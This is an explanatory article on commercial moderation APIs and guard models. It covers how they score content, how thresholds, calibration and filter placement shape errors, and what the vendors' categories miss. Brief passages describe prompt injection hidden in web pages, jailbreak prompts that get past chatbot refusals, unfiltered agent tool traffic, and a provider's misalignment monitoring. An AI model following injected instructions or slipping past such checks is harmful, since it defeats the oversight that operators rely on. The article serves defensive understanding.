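# Centralised safety filtering through moderation APIs: what it catches, how it fails, and how it compares with decentralised filtering

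## What is a moderation API, and what makes one centralised?

A moderation API is an online service that checks text or images for harmful content for other companies' software. An application, such as a chatbot, comment section or online game, sends content to the service. A classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) runs on the service's machines and returns a score for each kind of harm it covers, such as hate, violence, self-harm or sexual material. The application uses the scores to decide whether to show the content, hide it or pass it to a person. Programmers also use the term "moderation endpoint", which is the web address that receives these requests. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all run such services.

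Companies use moderation APIs mostly for practical reasons. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues point out in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial services, that human moderators are expensive, cannot keep pace with a large platform and often suffer from what they have to read. Training a classifier in-house means collecting and labelling many examples of unpleasant material. Calling someone else's classifier takes a few lines of code, and OpenAI's is free.

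Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective on 23 February 2017 (Engadget, *Alphabet fights toxic comments with machine learning*, 2017). Perspective scored reader comments by how closely they resembled comments that human reviewers had labelled toxic. The New York Times tested an early version. A team there was reading about 11,000 comments a day before posting them, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. OpenAI opened its own endpoint in August 2022. At first the company offered it only for text generated by OpenAI's API, and *New and improved content moderation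 tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ruled out "third-party traffic". In 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a classifier that builds on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text and is free to all developers. By then operators could also use a guard model, which judges whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy and can often run on the operator's own machines, without a call to a vendor. Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, was an early downloadable guard model.

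### One message, from the user to the decision

A tutoring company might run its chatbot on another firm's language model. When a student types a message, the company's server copies it into a request to the moderation endpoint. OpenAI's *Create moderation* lists two fields for this request: the input (text, a list of texts, or text together with images) and the name of the moderation model. There is no field for the student's age, the subject of the lesson or what the company permits, so the classifier has that information only if the company includes it in the text.

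The reply contains an overall true-or-false value called "flagged". For each of 13 categories, it also gives a true-or-false value, a score between 0 and 1, and whether the score was based on text, an image or both. In the sample reply on OpenAI's reference page, violence scores above 0.999, graphic violence 0.84, harassment 0.82 and hate less than 0.01. The content is flagged, and the categories marked true include violence and harassment but not hate. A neural network trained on labelled examples produces the scores.

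At this point nothing has happened to the student's message. In its moderation guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". The company might block the message, send a stock reply, alert a teacher or do nothing. Social platforms have more choices. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues list age barriers, country-specific blocks, temporary holds, warning labels, and leaving a post up but not recommending it. According to their audit, a moderator can make every decision using the score as a guide, or software can decide the clear cases and send only those near the cut-off to a person. A small site may let the software act without human review, which Jigsaw advises against.

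The vendor and the application's operator therefore share the decision. OpenAI writes the category definitions, trains the classifier and sets the cut-off that determines the flagged value. The operator chooses which categories matter, sets its own cut-offs and decides what happens when a score passes them. The operator needs these choices because the same sentence can be fine in one application and alarming in another. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the definitions they drew up for OpenAI's classifier, under which "I will kill you" counts as violence, but they concede that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. A site for crime writers can ignore the violence score, while the tutoring company might act when it reaches 0.3. Ready-made tools can limit these choices. The wrapper in *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail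 Usage*, from Mozilla.ai's documentation, rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score passes a threshold, so an operator's threshold can make the filter stricter than OpenAI's but not looser.

The application also has to plan for the filter's failure. According to OpenAI's guide, a moderation step that cannot complete may return an error instead of scores. The application can then let the message through, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed. The guide's sample code stops with an error, which amounts to failing closed, but developers don't have to copy it.

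### Where the filter sits

The tutoring company can check the student's message before it reaches the language model, the model's reply before it reaches the student, or both. An input check stops a harmful request early and saves the cost of answering it. An output check can catch a harmful reply to a question that looked innocent.

Checking the input first delays every reply, even though most messages are harmless. OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* shows how to avoid this delay by starting the moderation call and the chat call at the same time, then replacing the reply with a placeholder if the message is flagged. The company running the chatbot still pays for the replies it discards.

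Since 4 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026), developers can also request scores for the input and the output in the same call that generates the reply. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one commenter objected that this option does not stop the model from processing a bad input. Someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff agreed, and pointed developers who want to screen input beforehand to the standalone endpoint. Many chatbots also stream a reply, displaying it piece by piece as the model produces it, but the scores arrive only after the whole reply exists, so the user may have read the text before the application can act on its score. Where the model uses outside tools, the check covers what the model sends to a tool and what the tool sends back, if these appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names and descriptions.

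A moderation classifier's score is different from a chatbot's refusal. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, so a refusal such as "I can't help with that" comes from the same network that would otherwise have written the harmful answer. A moderation classifier is a separate model. It can score text that no chatbot wrote, and a prompt that persuades a chatbot not to refuse does not automatically lower the classifier's score. The operator can also set a threshold on the score, which isn't possible with a refusal. A chatbot may refuse a request that the classifier doesn't flag, or answer one that it does. OpenAI's guide warns that a refusal can itself be flagged, since text declining to explain how to build a weapon is still about weapons.

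### Counting the errors

A false positive is acceptable content that the filter flags; writers on content moderation call this over-moderation. A false negative is harmful content that the filter lets through, or under-moderation. Raising the threshold, the score above which an application treats content as flagged, produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

Harmful content is rare in ordinary traffic, which makes a filter's errors hard to summarise. Of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled for their 2023 paper, 0.04% included self-harm, or 40 in every 100,000. The table shows how an imaginary filter might handle 100,000 such prompts. Apart from that base rate, the counts are invented.

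| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 30 | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| No self-harm | 70 (false positives) | 99,890 | 99,960 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false negative rate is the remaining 25%. The false positive rate is only 0.07%, or 70 out of 99,960 harmless items, but seven flags in ten are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.92%, which is lower than the 99.96% a filter would score if it never flagged anything. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators' labels. Simple agreement could look arbitrarily high because nearly everything was harmless, so they used a measure that combines precision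 and recall.

Suppose the operator now lowers the threshold, and the filter catches 36 of the 40 harmful prompts but also flags 324 harmless ones. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 10%. Plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, measures the filter's performance across all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of harmful items in the test set, which is 0.0004 for the traffic above but 0.5 for a test set that is half harmful.

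An AUPRC therefore means little unless the reader knows the test set. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives 0.950 for sexual content, 0.841 for self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment, all measured on text from public sources, not live traffic. Scores also depend on whose definitions the test follows. On OpenAI's own test set, Markov and colleagues' classifier scored 0.80 for hateful content, compared with 0.69 for Perspective. On comments from Jigsaw's toxicity dataset, Perspective scored higher, at 0.98 to the classifier's 0.93, though OpenAI's categories matched Jigsaw's only approximately.

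A filter can also rank content fairly well but still fail in use because its threshold is wrong for the material. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran Perspective on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection that includes hate speech without slurs. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless items but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet its ROC AUC, the chance that a random hateful item scores higher than a random harmless one, was 83%. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate but also flagged more harmless items. In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues suggest threshold settings as a possible cause of errors across the services they tested.

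### Two meanings of "centralised"

Calling a filter centralised can mean that one party controls the rules and the model, so it decides what counts as hate and when to retrain the classifier. It can also mean that content passes through only one independent check before it reaches a reader. A filter can be centralised in one of these senses but not the other.

Two filters make independent judgements when knowing the errors of one doesn't help predict the errors of the other. If two independent filters each miss 25% of harmful items, about 6% get past both, but if they miss the same items, 25% do. More checks therefore don't always mean more independent judgements. When the tutoring company sends both the student's message and the chatbot's reply to OpenAI's endpoint, the same classifier checks both, so if it misses a coded slur in the message, it will probably miss it in the reply too.

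One vendor's endpoint that serves many applications is centralised in both senses, because the applications all rely on one classifier and one operator controls its rules and updates. If someone pastes a comment into fifty sites that call the same endpoint, the same classifier checks it each time. Each application sets its own thresholds, but the vendor controls what the scores mean. OpenAI says that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies relying on particular scores may need recalibration, so the effect of a threshold can change even when the application's code stays the same.

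A filter inside a provider's own model service can leave the application with less control. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues write that OpenAI's moderation classifier also serves as the hate speech filter for ChatGPT, where the provider alone decides what happens after a flag. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a more recent check that covers more than speech. GPT-6 Astra, released to developers on 3 September, came with "misalignment monitoring", which runs during agent work (tasks that the model carries out over many steps) and can stop a conversation for review. The application cannot weigh a score first. A provider may apply several such checks to the same content, but a single company runs them all, and it is hard to know from outside how independent they are.

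Control is decentralised when each operator runs its own guard model. The operator picks the version, sets the thresholds and decides when to update, and no vendor can alter the copy on its machines. But if a thousand operators download the same model and keep the default settings, their filters all make the same judgements and have the same blind spots. I would call that decentralised control with centralised judgement, and it is probably the easiest of these arrangements to misdescribe.

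Several filters under different owners can differ on both counts. ElevenLabs, an audio AI company, uses OpenAI's endpoint alongside its own filters, according to OpenAI's 2024 announcement, so two companies judge its output. Networks of AI models that pass messages to one another can also be filtered this way, with each model screening its own traffic. A harmful instruction that passes through three such models would be checked six times, once on the way into each model and once on the way out. If all three use the same guard model, the six checks may amount to little more than one.

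## How does a piece of text become a score and then a decision?

OpenAI has published a detailed account, by Markov and colleagues, of how it built the text classifier behind its 2022 endpoint. In June 2026 it was still referring developers to that account for how it collects and labels data.

### Building the classifier

Markov and colleagues began by dividing undesired content into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and they graded the first three by severity. Under hate, the most severe grade covers threats and calls for violence against a group, and a milder one covers derogatory stereotypes. Two more grades cover text that the filter should not flag: neutral mentions of a group, and hate speech that someone quotes in order to comment on it. Annotators could use the grades to label difficult cases, which reduced disagreement between them. The finished classifier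 predicts eight categories: the five broad ones plus sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence.

Annotators labelled examples under written instructions, which OpenAI revised after meetings about cases where annotators and its own auditors disagreed. In each category, auditors checked ten items that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the current model rated as more likely harmful than not. The first group revealed labels that were too harsh, and the second revealed harmful text that annotators had missed. OpenAI also looked for mistakes by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half and having it score the other half. Items where the model and the existing label disagreed were flagged. Auditors checked a random portion of the flagged items, and if more than 30% of that sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged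 items.

Finding enough harmful examples was a bigger problem. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 96.6% of items were safe, so annotators labelling random samples would have spent nearly all their time on harmless text. OpenAI used active learning instead, in which the current version of a model helps choose what people label next. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest classifier. It picked some items at random, so that the training data still resembled real traffic. It picked others because they scored high and were probably harmful, or because they scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After annotators labelled these items, OpenAI retrained the classifier and repeated the cycle.

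Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples, and in each of three rounds the team selected about 2,000 items from a pool of 500,000 for labelling. About 40% of the actively chosen items were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the actively chosen items, compared with 0.09% of the random ones. Threatening hate made up 0.67%, compared with 0.03%, so even with active learning a batch of 2,000 would contain only about 13 examples of it.

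OpenAI filled such gaps with machine-written text. The team could find few public examples of self-harm content, so it had GPT-3 write some. One prompt asked for an online forum post about cutting, narrated by a friend, a young teenage girl. The post had to include the word "camera", contain some errors and avoid the phrase "self-harm". But performance fell when the team added twice as many machine-written examples as the existing training set contained and labelled them only by what the prompt had requested.

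OpenAI also used synthetic examples to reduce bias. Early versions of the classifier scored the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. It labelled the sentence about people hateful and the one about the blanket safe, so the classifier could not get both right by reacting to "black" or "selfish" alone. Pairs like these, which differ only in the detail that should change the label, are called counterfactual examples. After OpenAI added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, average AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

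That gain is easy to overstate. It was measured from a model trained only on public data, and when OpenAI added 60,000 labelled items from its own traffic, the figure reached 0.843. The synthetic examples raised the self-harm figure only from 0.063 to 0.086, while the production data raised it to 0.621. In its developer note, OpenAI also credits the improvement to an earlier version of the model. Markov and colleagues concede that some bias remained and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score.

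Production data mattered so much because public datasets look different. They consist mostly of short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the messages in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer. Before it had many production labels, OpenAI tried to narrow the gap with domain adversarial training. A small extra network, the critic, learns to tell public text from production text using the classifier's internal representation of each. The classifier learns to make that difficult while still predicting the right categories. Training minimises

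L_c + λ · max L_d

where L_c is the classification error, L_d is the absolute difference between the critic's average output on public text and on production text, and λ is a weight that OpenAI set at 0.01. The production text needs no labels for this. With public data alone, the method raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once OpenAI had labelled production data, it added almost nothing for self-harm (0.621 to 0.632) and slightly hurt performance on hate (0.843 to 0.818).

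The trained classifier uses a small GPT model to turn a message into a list of numbers that represents its content. Eight small networks, called heads, each take that list and produce one score. The heads work separately, so the scores need not add up to 1, and a threat can score high for violence, hate and harassment at once.

To see what a score depended on, the team deleted pieces of text from training examples until the score fell below 0.8. This shortened the examples from an average of 722 characters to 16, so a high score usually depended on a few words. The team estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. Among the rest, some scores depended on stray full stops. Human testers also found that a "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

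### The model that answers today

The GPT-4o-based model that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 can score images in six categories and adds two text-only categories for advice on wrongdoing. On an internal test in 40 languages, which outsiders can't repeat, it scored 42% higher than its predecessor and did better in nine languages besides English, including Spanish, Chinese and Indonesian, than the old model did in English. OpenAI has given less detail about how it trained this model than it did in 2022, though it names the same data sources and methods: de-identified traffic, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic text.

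Developers had little to change. OpenAI said in a forum notice, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that the update was backwards compatible. According to toddviola (2025), a contributor to a plug-in for the website software Drupal, OpenAI cut off access to its older text-moderation models on 27 October 2025. The contributor moved the plug-in to the new model with a 439-byte patch.

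Two years later, OpenAI appears to be serving the same model. Developers normally request "omni-moderation-latest", which OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time. OpenAI's *omni moderation latest* page lists a fixed version dated 26 September 2024, and the developer note of June 2026 also describes that version. OpenAI's developer changelog announces no general replacement up to 24 November 2026, though it lists a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, released to approved organisations on 16 November. The accuracy figures in the June note date from the 2024 release and cover no later datasets.

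### Reading the response

The four fields in the endpoint's reply are "flagged", "categories", "category_scores" and "category_applied_input_types". OpenAI suggests starting with "flagged" and using the categories and scores for logging, audit trails and human-review queues. The last field shows which input types each category was applied to, which matters when an application sends a picture without text. Hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors are text-only categories, so the endpoint returns 0 for each of them when it receives only a picture. Violence does cover images, and in OpenAI's example a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for it. A photograph of a hateful slogan on a wall would score 0 for hate, and an application that read only the scores could treat the photograph as clean.

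Scores requested along with a generated answer use the same category fields, with one result for the model's input and one for its output. If the moderation step fails, the response can contain both an error and an answer that is ready to display. Code that checks only whether the flag is true could let that answer through. The same could happen if the scores are not where the code looks for them. In *New feature*, one commenter reported that the raw response held the scores in a different place than OpenAI's documentation specifies.

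These scores don't cover tools' names and descriptions, the schemas that specify a tool's inputs, or the schemas that set the format of an answer. When an application connects tools that other people wrote, the model may therefore receive outside text that no moderation step has scored.

The scores come only with the finished answer, so they suit chained calls, where one model's output becomes the next model's input, better than streamed chat. A commenter in *New feature* liked them for such chains because they save a separate request. A chatbot that blocks every flagged answer will sometimes replace a helpful refusal with a stock message.

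### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an application receives one million messages, of which 0.5% are harmful. At the chosen threshold, the filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful messages and misses 500. It also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Precision is 4,500 out of 14,450, or 31%, so more than two flags in three are wrong. If a moderator needs 30 seconds for each flag, checking them all takes about 120 hours.

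The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of messages that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. With the same filter, precision would be 83% if 5% of messages were harmful, and only 4% if 0.05% were. A vendor cannot promise a precision without knowing the customer's traffic.

Suppose that a higher threshold cuts recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The filter flags 3,500 harmful messages and 995 harmless ones, and precision rises to 78%. The operator avoids 8,955 false flags but lets through another 1,000 harmful messages. The higher threshold is better only if a missed harmful message does less damage than about nine false flags. A games forum might accept the extra missed messages, but a service for teenagers in distress probably wouldn't.

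### Can an operator read a score as a probability?

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so 80% of the messages that score 0.8 for violence should be violent. In 2024, OpenAI claimed that its new model's scores represented probabilities more accurately than before. The AUPRC figures in its June 2026 note can't confirm this. AUPRC depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks items, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

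*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the calibration of other moderators. The benchmark combines about 200 items from each of seven public safety test sets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. It covers six general-purpose language models and four guard models, all with downloadable weights, plus three reference models, but not OpenAI's endpoint. Each general-purpose model decided whether to flag each item, and the main measure of its confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer.

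Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with errors from 0.126 to 0.368. A model with low calibration error could still moderate poorly. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest errors, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest error. It missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of harmless ones.

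Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. An operator takes the log-odds of each score (the logarithm of the probability of "flag" divided by the probability of "don't flag") and divides them by a single number, fitted on labelled examples. The best values in Hu's tests ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by 2.7 turns a confidence of 99% into about 85%, and dividing by 9.0 turns it into about 62%. Scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of the decisions, because each score stays on the same side of 0.5.

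It doesn't change the ranking of items by confidence either, and that ranking determines how much human review helps. Hu simulated sending the lowest-confidence half of the items to a person and measured the error rate in the half that remained automated. The error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but it was still 24.7% for OLMo because that model often gave wrong answers high confidence.

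The guard models were better calibrated. Where Hu found no documented overlap with their training data, their calibration error averaged 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. All four guard models also raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average of 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

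The balanced test sets make the comparison between models fair, but the results don't carry over directly to live traffic. A classifier might be perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, so that 90% of messages scoring 0.9 are harmful. On the traffic in the example above, where 0.5% is harmful, only about 4% of messages with that score would be harmful, assuming that the harmful and harmless messages otherwise resembled those in the test. Operators therefore need to calibrate on a sample of their own traffic. Hu's items were all in English and included no earlier turns of conversation. Some results also depended on the prompt. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "don't flag" reversed the direction of error in four cases, all with Gemma or OLMo.

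### Filtering the prompt, the answer or both

The same classifier can have very different effects depending on what it checks and what happens after it flags something. In July 2026, Hu, Park and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire compared these options in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, using 1,250 prompts that annotators had written about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The team sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, ran Microsoft's Azure moderation service on the prompts and answers, and had people label the results. An answer counted as useful if the user saw it and it was harmless and relevant. A refusal could qualify if it addressed the request.

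| Arrangement | Useful answer shown | Harmful answer shown | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Filter the prompt | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Filter the answer | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Filter both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Filter the answer and rewrite if flagged | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

Filtering only the answer preserved far more of the useful replies than filtering the prompt, while filtering both let through the least harm. This is probably because modern chat models already handle most harmful requests safely, so a filter on the answer has to catch only the harmful answers they still give. A filter on the prompt blocks the request before the model can refuse it well.

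Of the 622 conversations the prompt filter blocked, only 41 began with a prompt that annotators considered safe. Most of the useful answers lost were therefore good responses to harmful prompts, in which the chatbot would usually have declined or redirected the request. An operator that doesn't mind showing these users a stock message instead loses much less than the usefulness gap in the table.

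A second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset. GPT-5 wrote the answers, a different filter screened the text, and language models acted as judges. The order was the same as in the first test, but the gaps were smaller. Filtering the answer left 92.55% of conversations with a useful reply, compared with 84.31% when filtering the prompt. Harmful answers reached the user in 0.62% of conversations with answer filtering and 0.28% with prompt filtering.

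The difference appeared even smaller on real traffic. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 production inputs from two days. Switching from filtering both the prompt and the answer to filtering only the answer reduced blocks on safe prompts from 0.1183% to 0.0931% of inputs, or from about 178 to 140. The share of displayed answers that were harmful rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, about two more answers. Under either setup, about four in five blocks were on conversations that began with a safe prompt, roughly in line with the base-rate arithmetic. Some of those blocks may still have stopped a harmful answer. An automatic grader assigned the labels because privacy rules kept people from reading the content.

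The best arrangement depends on how much harm an operator will tolerate. On the hand-written prompts, an operator with a limit of 2.4% could filter only the answer, one with a limit of 1% would have to filter both the prompt and the answer, and no arrangement got below 0.96%. Checking earlier also matters when an application acts through tools, because the model may have already sent an email or deleted a file by the time its final answer is checked.

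Rewriting flagged answers avoids most blocks. When the filter flagged an answer, a small language model wrote either a safer version or a refusal that addressed the request, and the filter checked the new text once. Of 120 rewritten answers, 117 passed this second check, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. The fastest setup added an average of 0.47 seconds to each flagged conversation, not counting the filter's own checks. Setups that used GPT-5 for rewriting took more than 17 seconds.

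Rewriting did not help with harmful answers that the filter missed. Of the 46 harmful answers the models produced without a filter, 30 did not trigger the answer filter, so they reached users with or without rewriting. Rewriting also removed some useful material. Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 examples and found answers on topics close to self-harm that had lost a crisis line or similar resource. The harm and relevance labels did not reflect this loss.

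## What do moderation APIs catch, and what falls outside their categories?

A moderation API scores only the kinds of harm that its vendor has defined. It can miss a harmful message because the classifier misjudges content that one of its categories covers, or because no category covers the content. An operator can reduce the first kind of miss by lowering a threshold, but that does little for the second kind, because the vendor never trained the classifier to give such content a high score.

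### OpenAI's 13 categories

The table shows what OpenAI's endpoint looks for. The AUPRC figures are OpenAI's own, from the 2024 release.

| Category | What it covers | Inputs | AUPRC (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | Text, images | 0.950 |
| violence | Death, violence or physical injury | Text, images | 0.875 |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Text | 0.872 |
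| self-harm | Content that promotes or depicts suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Text, images | 0.841 |
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Text | 0.832 |
| self-harm/intent | The speaker is harming themselves or intends to | Text, images | 0.826 |
| violence/graphic | Death, violence or injury in graphic detail | Text, images | 0.822 |
| hate | Hate based on race, gender, religion, disability and similar traits | Text | 0.790 |
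| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | Text | 0.747 |
| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | Text | 0.725 |
| hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm towards the group | Text | 0.711 |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement or instructions for self-harm | Text, images | 0.673 |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Text | 0.637 |

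Every narrow category has a lower AUPRC than the broad one it belongs to. Threatening harassment, for example, scores 0.637, while harassment as a whole scores 0.832. Telling a threat from an insult may be harder than spotting hostility, but narrow categories also usually have fewer examples, which by itself tends to lower AUPRC. OpenAI doesn't give the share of harmful items for each category, so the table doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

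The definitions leave some gaps. Hateful content aimed at chess players counts as harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group. The illicit category covers advice on committing illicit acts, so the phrase "how to shoplift" fits. Read literally, the category excludes a phishing email that asks for someone's bank password, because the email attempts fraud without explaining how to commit it.

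Six of the categories accept images, but OpenAI's sheet gives no accuracy figures for images. In the other seven, an image automatically scores 0. An application could extract any words from the image and send them as text, which would help catch a hateful slogan but not a racist caricature.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint doesn't classify audio, according to the company's guide, so a voice application has to transcribe speech first. The transcript loses the tone that can turn a polite sentence into a threat. Amazon Web Services has described a speech service that uses both words and tone to score toxicity in seven categories.

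### How other vendors divide up harm

Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety as an API and uses the same classifiers in Foundry, its platform for AI models and agents. Amazon's equivalent platform is Bedrock, and operators can call its guardrails without running a Bedrock model. The table compares OpenAI's list with those in Microsoft's guardrails overview, AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* and Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*. Microsoft labels some features "preview", meaning it has not fully released them.

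| Kind of content | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon Bedrock | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment or insults | Yes | Within hate | Yes | If based on a protected characteristic |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Crime or dangerous acts | Illicit advice | No general category | Misconduct | Yes |
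| Attempts to manipulate the model | No | Separate detectors | Yes | Yes |
| Personal information | No | Separate detector (preview) | Separate filter | Yes |
| Claims that a source doesn't support | No | Separate detector (preview) | Separate check | No |
| Medical, financial or legal advice | No | No | Only if the operator defines it | Yes |
| Copied text or code | No | Separate detectors | No | No |

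All four vendors cover hate, sexual content and violence, but they draw the boundaries differently. Mistral's hate category includes bullying only when it targets a characteristic such as race or disability, so an ordinary personal insult may fall outside it. Microsoft's sexual category includes child exploitation, but *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* rules out using the service to detect illegal child exploitation images.

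The most important difference for a service aimed at teenagers is probably that Amazon Bedrock has no named self-harm category. Comprehend, Amazon's text-analysis service, doesn't have one either. Its toxicity detection covers seven categories (graphic language, harassment, hate speech, insults, profanity, sexual content and violence) and supports only English. A Bedrock operator who notices the gap could define self-harm as a "denied topic".

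The results also measure different things. Microsoft grades the severity of content as safe, low, medium or high. Bedrock filters content by the classifier's confidence that it belongs in a category, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, and OpenAI's scores also represent confidence. A high confidence score doesn't mean that the content is severe. In AWS's *Trust and safety*, for example, Comprehend gives "You are so obtuse" a confidence score of 0.92 for insult, but many operators would allow the comment.

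Microsoft's documentation also makes its severity settings easy to misread. The "low" setting blocks the most, because it flags content of low severity and above, but Microsoft calls it the least restrictive. It calls "high", which flags only the most severe content, the most restrictive. An operator who follows these descriptions could get the opposite of the filtering they wanted.

Some of Microsoft's severity grades would also matter to a school. Microsoft grades references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium-severity violence even when the text doesn't endorse them. But it lists history among the contexts in which violent terms can be safe, so the definitions don't make clear how the filter will treat a history lesson, and the operator would have to test it.

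Vendors also change their category lists. Mistral has deprecated its previous moderation model, and the replacement updates the categories for dangerous content, crime and jailbreaking. Amazon Comprehend had a separate classifier for unsafe prompts, which treated requests for medical, legal, political or financial advice as unsafe. Amazon closed it to new customers on 30 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*.

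Operators can fill some gaps themselves. Bedrock lets them block chosen topics and exact words, such as a competitor's name. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes custom categories, which an operator creates by uploading examples and training the service to find similar content. These tools work best for harms the operator can anticipate.

### Harms that few categories cover

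Moderation classifiers have difficulty detecting false information because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. Microsoft and Amazon try to address this with grounding checks, which compare a chatbot's answer with source material that the application supplies. If a shop's policy allows returns within 30 days and its chatbot promises 90, a grounding check could flag the mismatch. It can't verify that the policy itself is correct, and it can't check an answer without a source. Amazon also offers checks against logical rules that the operator sets.

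Privacy filters look for details such as names, addresses and account numbers. A message can contain these without violating anyone's privacy, as when a customer gives an address to receive a parcel. Bedrock can therefore mask personal details instead of blocking the whole message. Mistral's category covers text that requests, shares or tries to elicit such details, but OpenAI's endpoint has no category for them.

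OpenAI's list also leaves out prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions. The user may type it, or someone may hide it in a web page or document that the model will read. Microsoft has a separate detector for each case. The protection they give depends on where the operator switches them on, especially for agents, which act through tools. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely overrides the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's violence filter covers the user's message and the final answer, but not what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool returns.

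None of the four vendors has a separate category for biological weapons or computer hacking. Their broader categories may still catch a request whose purpose is plain. OpenAI's illicit category could cover instructions for breaking into a computer, and Microsoft's violence category covers weapons. Technical questions are harder to classify because a laboratory method or a piece of code may have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the wording may not show which one the user intends.

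Mistral comes closest to covering specialist advice, with separate categories for health, finance and law. But these include any detailed or tailored advice, good or bad. That might be useful to a bank that doesn't want its chatbot to recommend shares. A medical application would probably have to switch the health category off and find another way to catch dangerous answers.

### Would these filters have prevented known chatbot failures?

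*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation systems on conversations that had already caused trouble. The researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps in existing filters. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources. They kept 68 cases in which a text chatbot's behaviour could harm the organisation running it and in which all or much of the conversation was public.

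For each case, the team also made a safe version. GPT-4o drafted better replies for the chatbot, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and the researchers reviewed and edited the drafts. They then ran ten moderation systems on both sets of conversations. For comparison, they asked three general-purpose language models to act as moderators, using a list of ten hazards the team had drawn up from the incidents.

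| System | Type | Failures caught (of 68) | False alarms (of 68 safe versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | API | 8 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | Guard model | 24 | 12 |
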